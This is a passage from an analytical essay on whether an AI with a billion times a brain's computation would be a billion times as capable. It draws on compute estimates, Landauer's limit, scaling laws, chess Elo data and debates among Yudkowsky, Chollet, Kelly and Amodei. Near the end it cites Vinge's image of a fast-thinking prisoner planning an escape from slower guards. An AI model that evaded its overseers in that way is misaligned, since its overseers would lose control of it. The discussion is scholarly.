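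In the comments on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a chip engineer estimated that a model could run one to two million times faster than a brain if each of its 175 billion connections had its own multiplying circuit. It would need about 310,000 times the silicon of an H100, the Nvidia chip that succeeded the A100. Another participant objected that a flat chip with 10<sup>15</sup> such circuits would cover 2 square kilometres. Light takes about five microseconds to cross a chip that size, which would limit the clock to a few hundred thousand ticks per second. The engineer replied that designers would use thousands of smaller chips with optical links between them. This would allow a faster clock, but a signal would still have to pass through every layer of the model before the next token could begin. The engineer also doubted that anyone would build such a machine, because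 slower systems that share hardware among many users earn more from the same silicon.

### Total computation

Sequential speed misses most of what a brain does, because so much of the brain's work is parallel. Total computation, measured in arithmetic operations per second (FLOP/s), includes that parallel work. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, written for the grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any mental task a brain can perform. He consulted more than 30 experts.

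Carlsmith's main method counts the signals arriving at synapses, the connections between neurons. The brain has 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, and he thinks an average neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, which gives 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> signals per second. At 1 to 100 operations per signal, that is 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. He considers it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is enough, and puts the chance that more than 10<sup>21</sup> is needed at under 10 percent. Kurzweil's higher figure of 10<sup>19</sup>, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, assumes many more signals per connection each second and more calculations per signal.

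Carlsmith also scaled up from parts of the brain that computers can partly imitate. Neural networks that predict the retina's output suggest 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s for the whole brain, and networks that classify images suggest 10<sup>13</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>17</sup>. He gives these estimates less weight because the retina is unusually specialised and the visual cortex does much more than classify images. All his figures estimate how much computing power might be enough to match the brain, not how many FLOP/s the brain itself performs. He compares this to working out how many bricks would replace a steel bridge. The steel bridge contains no bricks, and a cleverer brick design might need fewer than he estimates.

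An H100 chip performs about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s and draws 700 watts. The largest AI data centres hold several hundred thousand chips, and newer chips are faster, so 500,000 H100s reasonably approximate a big cluster.

| FLOP/s assumed for one brain | Brains matched by one H100 | Brains matched by 500,000 H100s | Power for a billion brains on H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>13</sup> | 100 | 50 million | 7 GW |
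| 10<sup>15</sup> | 1 | 500,000 | 700 GW |
| 10<sup>17</sup> | 0.01 | 5,000 | 70,000 GW |
| 10<sup>21</sup> | 0.000001 | 0.5 | 700 million GW |

The world generates about 3,500 gigawatts of electricity on average. At Carlsmith's central estimate, the chips alone would use a fifth of that to match the computation of a billion brains. At the bottom of his range, a handful of large power stations could run them, and at 10<sup>21</sup> they would need about four times all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Any claim that a cluster equals a given number of human brains depends on which of these estimates the speaker uses.

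Matching the brain's computation isn't enough to match its abilities. An H100 has matched the central estimate since 2022, but Carlsmith stresses that the necessary software could be extremely hard to create. The amount of computation doesn't determine speed either. According to the clock-speed post's calculation, 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s would be enough to run a language model from the time of the post at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second, while a person whose brain has that capacity types one word per second.

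FLOP/s also don't measure how fast a system can move information internally. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* compares brains and computers on a benchmark for this, the number of links in a network that a machine can follow per second. It puts the brain at 0.18 to 6.4 × 10<sup>14</sup> links per second, up to ten times the rate of the supercomputers of the time, which performed 500 to 600 FLOP per link. Carlsmith reports that if the brain had the same ratio, it would perform 10<sup>16</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, well above his central estimate.

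### Energy

The brain runs on about 20 watts. If it performs the equivalent of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, it does 35 times as much computation per joule as an H100 chip. If the figure is closer to 10<sup>13</sup>, the chip is already about three times as efficient as the brain.

How far could efficiency rise? In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer found a minimum for any machine that erases information. Erasing a bit forces two possible states into one, and the machine has to make up for the lost possibilities by releasing heat into its surroundings. The least it can release depends on the temperature *T* and on Boltzmann's constant *k*, which relates temperature to energy. At body temperature, 310 kelvin,

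$$E = kT\ln 2 = 1.38\times10^{-23} \times 310 \times 0.693 \approx 3\times10^{-21}\ \text{joules}$$

and 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, pay for at most

$$\frac{20}{3\times10^{-21}} \approx 7\times10^{21}\ \text{erasures per second.}$$

If every operation erased just one bit, a machine running on the brain's 20 watts could reach 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s, seven million times the central estimate for the brain. Carlsmith lowers this to about 10<sup>21</sup> for operations on 8-bit numbers and about 10<sup>19</sup> for multipliers of current design. A machine that erases bits would therefore need at least 3 kilowatts to do a billion times the brain's computation, or about 2 megawatts if its multipliers followed current designs. Cooling the machine lowers the minimum energy needed to erase a bit in proportion to the temperature, but on Earth the refrigerator uses at least as much energy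 as the cooling saves.

At Landauer's limit, a machine with a billion times the brain's computing power would draw three kilowatts, as much as a kettle, so the limit doesn't rule out running one in a data centre. The obstacle is engineering, since an H100 uses about 240 million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit on each operation.

A machine could also avoid the limit by not erasing information. An ordinary circuit that outputs "yes" only if both of its inputs are "yes" destroys information, because the inputs can't be worked out from a "no". A reversible circuit keeps enough information to run the step backwards. Carlsmith notes that, in theory, even very complicated computations need few erasures and the extra steps and memory required are manageable, but reversible computers are still experimental.

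A billion minds running at ordinary speed would be easier to cool than one mind running a billion times faster, because they could spread out over as much land as they need. The single fast mind would have to be small, because light is only 2.5 million times as fast as the fastest nerve signals, which travel at 120 metres per second. If it had the brain's pattern of connections, its signals would have to travel distances 400 times shorter, which would shrink a 15-centimetre brain to under half a millimetre. Most nerve fibres carry signals much more slowly than 120 metres per second, so the machine could probably be larger, perhaps a centimetre across. Even if every operation used only the minimum energy set by Landauer's limit, a machine of that size would have to shed at least 3 kilowatts, about six times as much heat per square centimetre as an H100 chip.

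### Sharing knowledge and adding copies

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, thinks the decisive advantage of machines is how they share what they learn. A digital model can run on any suitable computer, so it survives the loss of its hardware, whereas a brain's knowledge is tied to its particular neurons and dies with them. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), Hinton calls these two kinds of computation immortal and mortal. A mortal system can pass on its knowledge only by getting a pupil to imitate it, which is slow. Thousands of copies of a digital model can each study different data and then average the changes to their weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection, so that every copy learns from all the data.

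Geoffrey Hinton, quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, says that copies of a digital AI with a trillion connections share something like a trillion bits in each exchange. *Does Biological Intelligence Have Any Advantages Over Digital Intelligence?* puts human communication at 39 to 60 bits per second, and some neuroscientists put human behaviour as a whole at only about 10. At 39 to 60 bits per second, a trillion bits would take 500 to 800 years of uninterrupted talk. A network link that carries 100 billion bits per second needs ten seconds, so it is about two billion times as fast. Hinton's own figure, in the abstract for his 2025 *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* at the University of Bristol, is "millions of times more efficient".

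The ratio is accurate, but the number of bits exchanged is a poor measure of knowledge gained. Most of the trillion bits describe tiny adjustments, many of them redundant. For example, the message "The bridge is closed" takes very few bits but can save a driver an hour, because the driver already knows about bridges.

Machines also learn less efficiently from experience. In *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, Hinton told Yascha Mounk that the largest language models have about a trillion connections and learn from trillions of examples, while a person has a hundred trillion connections and lives for about two billion seconds. A model has roughly a thousand times as much experience to learn from, which largely explains why, as Hinton says, chatbots know thousands of times more than any one person. By Chollet's standard, which rewards learning from little experience, knowledge gained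 from more experience does not show greater intelligence.

OhmyNews' *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* ("Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?") accuses Hinton of misleading the public. Its main objection is that chatbots don't learn while they talk to users. Companies do nearly all the training before release, and what looks like learning afterwards is stored text that the model consults. This fairly describes how companies run most chatbots, and it means that every copy doesn't instantly know what any other has just heard. The article also argues that updates from different copies may push the same weight in opposite directions, and that rounding differences between machines prevent copies from being exactly identical. These points are weaker, because developers already average conflicting updates across thousands of chips when they train a large model, and small rounding errors don't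 stop them. A more serious restriction is that the copies need a common format. Bostrom expects that many pairs of machine minds, including the first emulated brains, could not swap memories directly.

Copying is useful even without further learning. Training a surgeon takes decades, and each new one has to start from nothing, whereas a trained model can be running on a thousand more machines within minutes. Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A *collective* superintelligence is a system of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing mind, a *speed* superintelligence does what a human mind can do but much faster, and a *quality* superintelligence can do things people can't do in practice. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide to his chapter on these forms, illustrates the difference between the first two with the task of finding a fact on the internet. Someone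 who worked ten times faster would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching together would be only a little quicker than one. A mind ten times faster can do ten people's work by taking their parts in turn, but ten people can replace it only if the task divides into parts, and even then they lose time communicating.

The guide allows one exception: a group may bring together different knowledge and approaches. Identical copies have much less of this to offer. Suppose *n* copies estimate something, their errors are equally large on average, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. Averaging their answers is then as good as averaging the answers of

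$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent estimators. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand copies are worth 9.9 independent ones, and a billion copies are worth 10. Giving the copies different information or instructions would lower the correlation, but a blind spot from their shared training would remain in all of them. The formula applies only to pooled judgement. If a million copies each translate a different book, they translate a million books, however alike they are.

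Human science may show how poorly a collective can scale. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* counted major advances on four lists and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, about as much as the number of scientists rose. The commenter blamed limited attention, since scientists can't read most of what their colleagues write. A physicist who had worked on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, replied that the easy discoveries were gone. The first graphene experiments needed a sheet of the material and a few wires. A few years later, a publishable experiment needed a clean stack of several layers, which was extremely hard to make. The counts are weak evidence, because the comment doesn't set out the data and any list of "major" advances has limited room. Which explanation is right matters for machines, because copies that share their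 memories would largely escape the attention problem but would still run out of easy discoveries, and sooner than people do.

### Waiting for the world

Even a fast mind often has to wait for something slower. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, pointed out in 1967 that the part of a job that can't be accelerated limits the gain from accelerating the rest. If a share *p* of the job becomes *s* times as fast, the whole job becomes

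$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+\dfrac{p}{s}}$$

times as fast. Take a ten-year research project that consists of nine years of thinking and one year of waiting for experiments. A mind a thousand times faster does the thinking in just over three days, and the project takes a year and three days. A mind a billion times faster thinks for a third of a second, and the project still takes a year. The billionfold mind finishes ten times sooner than people would, and its extra factor of a million over the thousandfold mind has saved three days. To finish even half a billion times sooner, it would have to cut the waiting to about a third of a second in ten years.

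However, a faster mind could redesign the experiments. Amdahl's law assumes the waiting time is fixed, but much of the waiting in human research reflects how people work. They run experiments one after another because they need months to interpret each result, and they run some that more careful analysis would have made unnecessary. If the faster mind could learn as much from one month of experiments as people learn from a year, the project would finish 120 times sooner rather than ten times sooner. It could also replace some experiments with simulations where the physics is well known and the computation is feasible.

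At a billion times human speed, one second would seem to last 32 years. *Superintelligence 5* mentions that a speed superintelligence might cope with such a slow world by being tiny or by living in a virtual one. An arm a thousand times shorter, moving at the same speed, completes its movement in a thousandth of the time. In the discussion of *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, though, the chip engineer argued that robots can't move and cameras can't gather enough light at anything like a million times human speed, and that the physical world would hold back research at much lower speeds.

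The benefit of faster thinking varies by field. Mathematical work involves hardly any waiting, so a faster mind would keep most of its advantage in mathematics. Experiments in AI research are largely training runs, which take less time only with more hardware or a more efficient method. Medical research is harder to speed up because a five-year survival rate, for example, takes five years to observe. A faster mind might find an earlier sign that predicts survival, but checking that sign requires patients whose five-year outcomes are already known.

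## How much ability a billionfold increase in computation buys

Suppose a machine has a billion times the computation of a brain and wastes none of it. How much more it can do depends on how fast the computation a problem needs grows with the problem's size. Searching documents for a name takes twice as much computation for twice as many documents, so a billion times the computation can search a billion times as many. For other problems, the computation needed grows much faster. A haulier can find the most valuable load that fits in a lorry by trying every combination of parcels, but each extra parcel doubles the number of combinations, because it can be either included or left out. If a computer can just finish this job for 40 parcels, one with a billion times the computation could finish it for about 70.

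| How the cost grows | What a billion times the computation buys |
|---|---|
| In proportion to size | a problem a billion times larger |
| With the square of the size | a problem 32,000 times larger |
| With the cube of the size | a problem 1,000 times larger |
| Doubles with each added element | 30 more elements |
| Grows tenfold with each added element | 9 more elements |

The choice of unit can move a problem from one row to another. A machine that guesses passwords gets through a billion times as many guesses, but that covers only about six more random lower-case letters. (C-test ONE counts in the second way, which is why a billion times the search adds only 30 bits.)

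Bengio was describing problems like those in the lower rows when he wrote of an "exponential wall of difficulty" and gave NP-hardness as the example. Many problems in scheduling, routing and packing are NP-hard. Every known method that solves all cases of such a problem needs an amount of computation that grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size, and most computer scientists doubt that any method can avoid this.

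However, this barrier applies only to guaranteeing the best answer in the worst case. A delivery firm can usually get within a few percent of the shortest route through thousands of stops on an ordinary computer. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, cite an estimate that a moderate-sized protein could take 10<sup>300</sup> shapes. For a program that tried them all, a billionfold gain in computation would remove nine of those 300 zeros. Yet in 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted protein structures with a median score of about 92 out of 100, because it had learned regularities from structures that laboratories had already worked out.

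François Chollet made a broader version of Bengio's argument in a 2017 essay, *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by MIRI, the research institute he co-founded. He argued that most of the problems in that average have no pattern. In a world made of them, a coin that had landed heads a thousand times in a row would be just as likely to land tails next. The real world has regularities, and a method that finds more of them does better. Yudkowsky is right about the theorem, but regularities don't always help. Cryptographers design codes without regularities that an attacker could use. Against a good code with a 128-bit key, a billion times the computation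 is like shortening the key to 98 bits, which still leaves 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> possibilities.

### Forecasting the weather

Weather is hard to predict because small errors in the starting data grow. Suppose they double every day and a half. If *e* is the initial error and *E* the error at which a forecast becomes useless, the forecast lasts

$$T = 1.5 \times \log_2\frac{E}{e}\ \text{days.}$$

Making *e* a billion times smaller adds thirty doublings, or 45 days. More computation alone can't supply that precision, because the starting data come from instruments. Thermometers accurate to a tenth of a degree would have to become accurate to a ten-billionth of a degree, everywhere in the atmosphere.

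Even 45 days is probably too many. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small features, such as individual clouds, grow much faster than errors in large ones. If he is right, each doubling of measurement detail extends the forecast by less than the last. For example, if the first doubling adds three days and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never exceeds six days.

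For decades, meteorologists put the limit of useful weather forecasts at about two weeks. *ChaosBench* (2024), a benchmark for long-range forecasting, found that the leading European forecasting system, which runs its model many times from slightly different starting points, was more accurate than the seasonal average for 15 to 20 days. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenge the two-week limit. They adjusted the starting conditions of GraphCast, a weather model trained on past data, to make its forecasts for 2020 as accurate as possible. This cut the average error at ten days by 86 percent, and some skill remained after 30 days.

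The result doesn't yet improve any forecast, because the researchers used the weather that followed to find the best starting conditions. When they gave the same conditions to another model, Pangu-Weather, the error fell by at most 21 percent, so part of the gain came from cancelling GraphCast's mistakes. Learned models may also make the problem look smaller than it is, since Tobias Selz and George Craig reported in 2023 that tiny errors grow far too slowly in Pangu-Weather.

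More computation has helped weather forecasters. According to Thompson and colleagues, the US weather agency NOAA increased its computing power almost a trillionfold between 1956 and 2017. Its average error in predicting temperatures three days ahead fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017, or by about a third of a degree for every tenfold increase in computation. At that rate, another billionfold increase would eliminate the remaining error, so the trend has to flatten before then. Doubling a weather model's resolution in all three dimensions takes eight times the computation, so a billionfold increase would allow ten doublings. The European model's grid squares, which were 9 kilometres wide in 2016, would shrink to about 9 metres.

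### Chess and Go

Games have ratings and a long record of programs that used different amounts of computation. Thompson and colleagues compared chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that each tenfold increase in computation was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points. In Go, the gain was 246. Both are about 73 points per doubling. *The New Chess World Champion*, an article about the chess program Komodo, puts an adult beginner at about 600 points and the human world champion of 1990 at 2,800. At 242 points per tenfold increase, a billionfold increase corresponds to 2,178 points, almost exactly the 2,200-point gap between the beginner and the champion.

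That rate probably overstates the effect of computation, because the later programs also had better software. Thompson and colleagues attribute 88 percent of the variation in chess strength to computation, but software and hardware improved together over those decades, so comparing programs can't cleanly separate their effects.

Letting one program play against itself with unequal time is more informative. Chessprogramming wiki's *Match Statistics* reports an experiment by Andreas Strangmüller, who played 3,000 games of Komodo 9.3 against itself at each of eight steps, always giving one side twice as much time as the other. Five of the steps are below, with wins per loss calculated from his percentages.

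| Basic time per game, in seconds | Gain in Elo | Draws | Wins per loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 against 10 | 144 | 49% | 7.7 |
| 80 against 40 | 112 | 58% | 6.8 |
| 320 against 160 | 93 | 65% | 7.3 |
| 1,280 against 640 | 59 | 73% | 4.3 |
| 2,560 against 1,280 | 51 | 77% | 4.3 |

Other tests also found that gains generally shrink as thinking time doubles. In Rebel's *time odds matches*, successive doublings from one second to sixteen gained Komodo Dragon 55, 47, 44 and 34 points. Stockfish 14, a rival program, gained 37, 35, 15 and 27. *The New Chess World Champion*, written around 2015, reports that the usual estimate had dropped from 50 points per doubling to about 30 within a decade.

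Part of this decline comes from the rating formula, because draws pull the expected score towards one half and stronger programs draw more. In *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, Laskos quotes another engine tester, Adam Hair, who found a much smaller decline when he left out the draws. Komodo's gain also declines less without draws, falling by 28 percent, from 355 points to 254, compared with 65 percent when all games are counted. So extra time still helps Komodo find better moves, but those moves change the result less and less often.

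Suppose a doubling were always worth 50 points. Thirty doublings would add 1,500, and the standard formula gives the stronger side an expected score of

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-1500/400}} \approx 0.9998.$$

The weaker side would draw one game in about 2,800 and lose the rest, which is very unlikely between strong chess programs. Komodo's gain shrank by about 14 percent per doubling. If this continued, thirty more doublings would add only 315 points, and an infinite number would add 320. A program 315 points ahead scores about 86 percent, for example by winning 72 games in a hundred and drawing 28. An extrapolation from eight doublings to thirty is weak evidence, but draws have to cap the ratings somewhere. *The New Chess World Champion* calculates that if a player rated 2,800 can draw one game in 50 against a program, the program's rating against that player can't exceed 3,600.

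Extra training can have diminishing returns too. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a program that learned by playing against itself until its progress levelled off about 400 points below the top of a scale based on Stockfish 13. The developers expect further training to add tens of points rather than hundreds. More computation might bring larger gains again if they used it for one of the changes they would try to get much further: a larger network, more search during the practice games, or fresher and more varied games to learn from.

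Better software can replace a lot of computation. *Useful data*, the Stockfish project's own collection of measurements, shows that Stockfish 14 needs about 6 times as long as Stockfish 17 to play equally well in fast games, and about 16 times as long in slower ones. Stockfish 17 ignores more of the moves that don't matter. Stockfish 10 examines 338 times as many positions as Stockfish 17 to look 49 plies ahead (a ply is one move by one player). A program that considered ten moves at every turn would see nine plies further with a billion times the computation. If Stockfish 17's search kept growing at the rate of its first 32 plies, the same increase would let it see about 41 plies further, although each ply is worth less because the program skips so many moves.

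People stopped being competitive with chess programs long before the programs approached any ceiling in skill. In 2021 Stockfish 13 was rated 3,547, which is 665 points above the highest rating any human has reached, Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. That lead implies an expected score of roughly 98 percent, though Stockfish's developers warn that ratings from different pools of opponents are hard to compare. A champion already loses nearly every game to a phone, so making the phone a billion times faster would hardly change the results.

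### Language models

Developers train a language model to predict the next token of a text. Its *loss* measures how badly it does this: the lower the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, the higher the loss. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss falls as a power of the computation *C* that goes into training:

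$$L = A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here *A* is a constant and α was about 0.05. With that exponent, each doubling of computation cuts the loss by about 3.4 percent. A billionfold increase multiplies the loss by 10<sup>−0.45</sup>, reducing it to 35 percent of its original value. A model that typically gave the right token a probability of 5 percent would then give it 34 percent.

In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised the formula by adding a floor to the loss, because nobody can predict text perfectly. For example, a sentence that begins "My sister's name is" has many plausible endings. Only the part of the loss above the floor can shrink, and it shrinks with a larger exponent than Kaplan's.

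Loss doesn't directly measure what a model can do, but *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) derives a link between the two. If *L* now stands for the loss above the floor, a model gets each token right with a probability of roughly *e<sup>−L</sup>*. If an answer needs *T* tokens and all of them must be right, the chance of a correct answer is *e<sup>−LT</sup>*, and for a small *L* the chance of an error is about *LT*. Halving the error rate therefore means halving *L*, which takes 2<sup>1/α</sup> times the computation, or about 90 times under Hoffmann's law.

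A billionfold increase is 4.6 such steps and makes errors 24 times rarer. A model that got one question in ten wrong would get one in 240 wrong. Its success rate would rise from 90 to 99.6 percent, which is only 1.1 times as high. If a task is a chain of independent steps and any mistake makes the whole task fail, the model could also complete tasks 24 times as long at the same success rate.

Real progress has been much faster than this calculation suggests. GPT-5's time horizon is roughly 50 to 60 times as long as GPT-4's, and OpenAI certainly didn't use a billion times the computation to train it. Most of the improvement must have come from something other than more computation, such as better methods, better data, and training models to reason at length before answering. The derivation also assumes that a model can't notice and correct a mistake, but current models often do.

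Better methods can also change how much a model gains from more computation. Fogelson and colleagues cite a 2025 study by several of the same researchers, which found that many improvements in training help large models more than small ones. Such improvements raise the exponent α. If α rose from 0.154 (the value behind the 90-fold figure) to 0.2, a billion times the computation would make errors 63 times rarer instead of 24. Any estimate for a billionfold increase therefore assumes that methods stay the same over the decades a developer would need to build up that much computation.

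Developers can also spend computation after training by letting a model reason for longer or try repeatedly. When a checker can recognise a correct answer, the share of problems solved within *k* attempts often follows

$$\ln(\text{share solved}) = a\,k^{b}$$

with *a* and *b* both negative. Suppose a model solves 10 percent of a set of problems on the first attempt and *b* is −0.3. It would then solve 75 percent within a thousand attempts, 96 percent within a million and 99.5 percent within a billion. The first thousandfold increase adds 65 percentage points and the last adds three. Without a reliable checker, the model could not tell which of its billion answers to submit.

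Fogelson and colleagues report two other findings on this use of computation. Toby Ord found in 2025 that longer reasoning brought sharply diminishing returns on METR's time horizon. Andy Jones found in 2021 that the strength of game-playing programs, measured against perfect play, eventually levels off as they search for longer.

Fogelson and colleagues also prove a result that bears on whether a slower side can ever catch up. They compare two developers whose computation grows exponentially, one faster than the other. On any measure with an upper limit, the gap between their models eventually shrinks to nothing, even though the gap in computation keeps growing. On a measure without a limit, the gap persists unless performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computation. (That is extremely slow: going from 10<sup>10</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup> operations raises it by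 the same amount as going from 10<sup>20</sup> to 10<sup>40</sup>.)

Their example is two software engineers. One checks an AI's code every few hours and wants it to be right each time, so will see less and less difference between the best model and a cheaper one. The other wants to hand over the longest possible project and will always prefer the best model. Similarly, augmented people who improve more slowly than AI would fall ever further behind in doublings, but could still get practically the same results on a task with a ceiling, such as diagnosing a known disease.

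### Small differences with large consequences

In some contests, a small advantage can win nearly everything. If a government gives its whole contract to the best-performing model, as in another of Fogelson and colleagues' examples, second place earns nothing, however narrow the margin. Repetition also amplifies a small advantage. A player who wins 55 percent of games wins a match of 101 games about 84 percent of the time and a match of 1,001 games 99.9 percent of the time. The same would apply to a trading firm that makes thousands of small bets against slightly weaker competitors. Even a competitor who was "a billion times" better could improve very little on such a result.

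The most familiar argument for large returns to intelligence is the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. A human brain is only about three times as large as a chimpanzee's and is built from much the same kinds of cells. But there are eight billion people and a few hundred thousand chimpanzees, whose survival depends largely on what people decide. Chollet wrote that believers in superintelligence treat intelligence as an almost supernatural power over the environment. Yudkowsky replied in MIRI's article that this is a good description of how a human would look to a chimpanzee.

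Yudkowsky adds that a more capable mind may use strategies the weaker one wouldn't recognise as solutions. Somebody from 1517 who was shown the design of an air conditioner wouldn't realise it could cool a house, because they wouldn't know how the pressure of a gas affects its temperature. This example supports Chollet better than it supports Yudkowsky. People in 1517 had the same brains as people today but lacked five centuries of accumulated knowledge, and Chollet's essay argues that human intelligence depends on a culture that stores such knowledge. For most of the history of our species, people with modern brains lived in small bands and didn't dominate the planet. The larger brain was probably necessary for everything that followed, but its benefits took a very long time to appear.

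Yudkowsky answers that a machine might not have to wait for a culture to accumulate knowledge. DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero began with only the rules of Go and, in three days of playing against itself, surpassed what people had learned about the game over many centuries. That is strong evidence that accumulated human knowledge can be unnecessary. But a computer can easily play millions of games of Go and determine the winner of each immediately. It can't learn to cure diseases by treating millions of imaginary patients.

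In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that people misjudge the scale of intelligence because they meet only other people. They place the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other, but the two have nearly the same brain design and would be almost indistinguishable on a scale that included mice and chimpanzees. If a small difference in brains separates an ordinary physicist from Einstein, a slightly larger one might have enormous effects, and an AI that reached the bottom of the human range might soon pass the top.

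The evidence from games is mixed. Chess programs took about 40 years to get from beginner level to beating the world champion, so the human range is wide when measured in programming effort, although much of that range reflects practice rather than talent. In Go, by contrast, AlphaGo beat the European champion in 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history, the next year.

*How smart could a superintelligence get?* uses the Spanish conquistadors to show that relatively small advantages in science, technology and planning have let some groups dominate others. As the supplement acknowledges, the conquistadors had no better brains than the Aztecs. They also had tens of thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed a large part of the Aztec population during the war. The episode shows how quickly a society can collapse against a better-equipped opponent, but not how much of the collapse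 was due to better thinking.

### What limits the returns

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes an economic approach in an October 2024 essay also called *Machines of Loving Grace*, asking how much an additional unit of intelligence achieves when other things are in short supply. He lists five limits: the speed of the outside world, the need for data, the complexity of some systems, human constraints such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics. Particle physicists, for example, are already very clever and mostly lack data from larger accelerators. Chaotic systems illustrate the limit of complexity, since Amodei doubts that even a very powerful AI could predict them much better than today's computers can.

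Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around some of these limits over time, for instance by designing better experiments. In biology, he expects millions of copies of an AI, each smarter than a Nobel laureate and 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, to produce 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. That would be an enormous change, but it is only a tenfold acceleration from the equivalent of at least tens of millions of additional researchers. Amodei admits that the figure is a guess, and he is unusually optimistic about AI.

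Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the magazine *Wired*, is more sceptical. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017) calls the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds back progress "thinkism". He argues that no amount of thought about the existing literature will reveal how a cell ages, because somebody has to run experiments, and cells can't be hurried. He allows that simulations can help, but says they run faster than reality only because they leave something out. He is right, though the omissions are often harmless. A weather model leaves out nearly everything and still gives a useful forecast days ahead. AlphaFold 2 spared biologists years of laboratory work on individual proteins, but it learned from roughly 170,000 structures that biologists had already determined by experiment.

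Kelly also thinks intelligence must be finite, because temperature, speed and every other physical quantity are, and he asks why people couldn't already be at the maximum. But a finite limit can be very far above the current level. The speed of light, for example, is about 200 million times walking pace.

His objection to a single scale of intelligence is better. A squirrel remembers thousands of hiding places, and a calculator outdoes everyone at arithmetic, but neither is smarter than a person. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) take a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, where they expect AI to keep combining superhuman abilities in some areas with subhuman ones in others. Such an AI's intelligence can't be expressed as a single multiple of a human's, although the AI could still win any contest that depends on its strengths.

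In 2017 Kelly found that the inputs to AI were growing exponentially, but he found no evidence that its ability was. When he asked Kurzweil for evidence, Kurzweil replied that AI improves by levels, and that each new level takes exponentially more computation and more complex algorithms. So Kurzweil, the source of the billionfold figure, expected exponential growth in computation to raise ability in equal steps. Kelly's statement is out of date for one measure, METR's time horizon, which has grown exponentially for years. Exponential growth can't last on measures with an upper limit, such as success rates.

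Chollet has since moved from arguing that intelligence depends on its situation to arguing that it has a maximum. Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, quotes a post in which Chollet calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". On this view, becoming more intelligent is more like making a ball rounder than building a taller tower, and once the ball is very round, little improvement remains. The bound follows from his definition of intelligence as efficient learning. According to Towell, Chollet thinks people are already close to the bound and can get most of machines' advantages in speed, memory and recall through tools.

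Towell accepts that learning efficiency has a limit but objects that evolution made people efficient only at the kinds of problem their ancestors faced. Like Chollet in 2017, he cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which supports his case no better than it supported Chollet's. Towell's point about tools is stronger. A person can record 500 variables in a notebook but can still think about only a handful at a time, and so may miss a pattern that depends on all of them. Towell thinks protein folding was such a problem, and that AlphaFold could solve it because it processed the interactions among all parts of a protein at once. People built AlphaFold, so in one sense they solved the problem with a tool, but they still can't follow how it reaches a particular structure and have to check the answer by experiment.

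## Whether more time or tools can make up for a lesser mind

If people can't follow how AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape, they may only lack time, paper or better software. But the human mind could also differ from AlphaFold in kind, as a dog's mind differs from a person's, and then none of these would help.

The dog example comes from Vernor Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993). Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, used "weak superhumanity" for a mind like ours that runs faster. Even that would be hard to control. He imagines a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his guards and could spend three years planning an escape while a minute and a half passed for them. "Strong superhumanity" would involve more than speed. Vinge imagines running a dog's mind very fast and asks, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?"

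Vinge clearly expects that extra centuries would add little to a dog's mind, and it is hard to disagree, since a dog can't write down what it has learned or follow written instructions. He thinks time would eventually stop helping people too. A human mind whose capacity never grew, he writes, would resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years. Nobody can test this. Humanity as a whole has kept finding new things for longer than that, but with a constant supply of new minds and a growing stock of books.

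The dog example shows that time can't close every gap, but not that there is another such gap above people. *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), another supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, attributes human success to a "spark of generality" that chimpanzees lack. Yudkowsky and Soares define superhuman AI as having this spark and being clearly better overall than the smartest individuals at solving problems, which doesn't require a second spark. However, they leave open whether a larger brain was enough to produce the first one. If it was, more growth might produce another.

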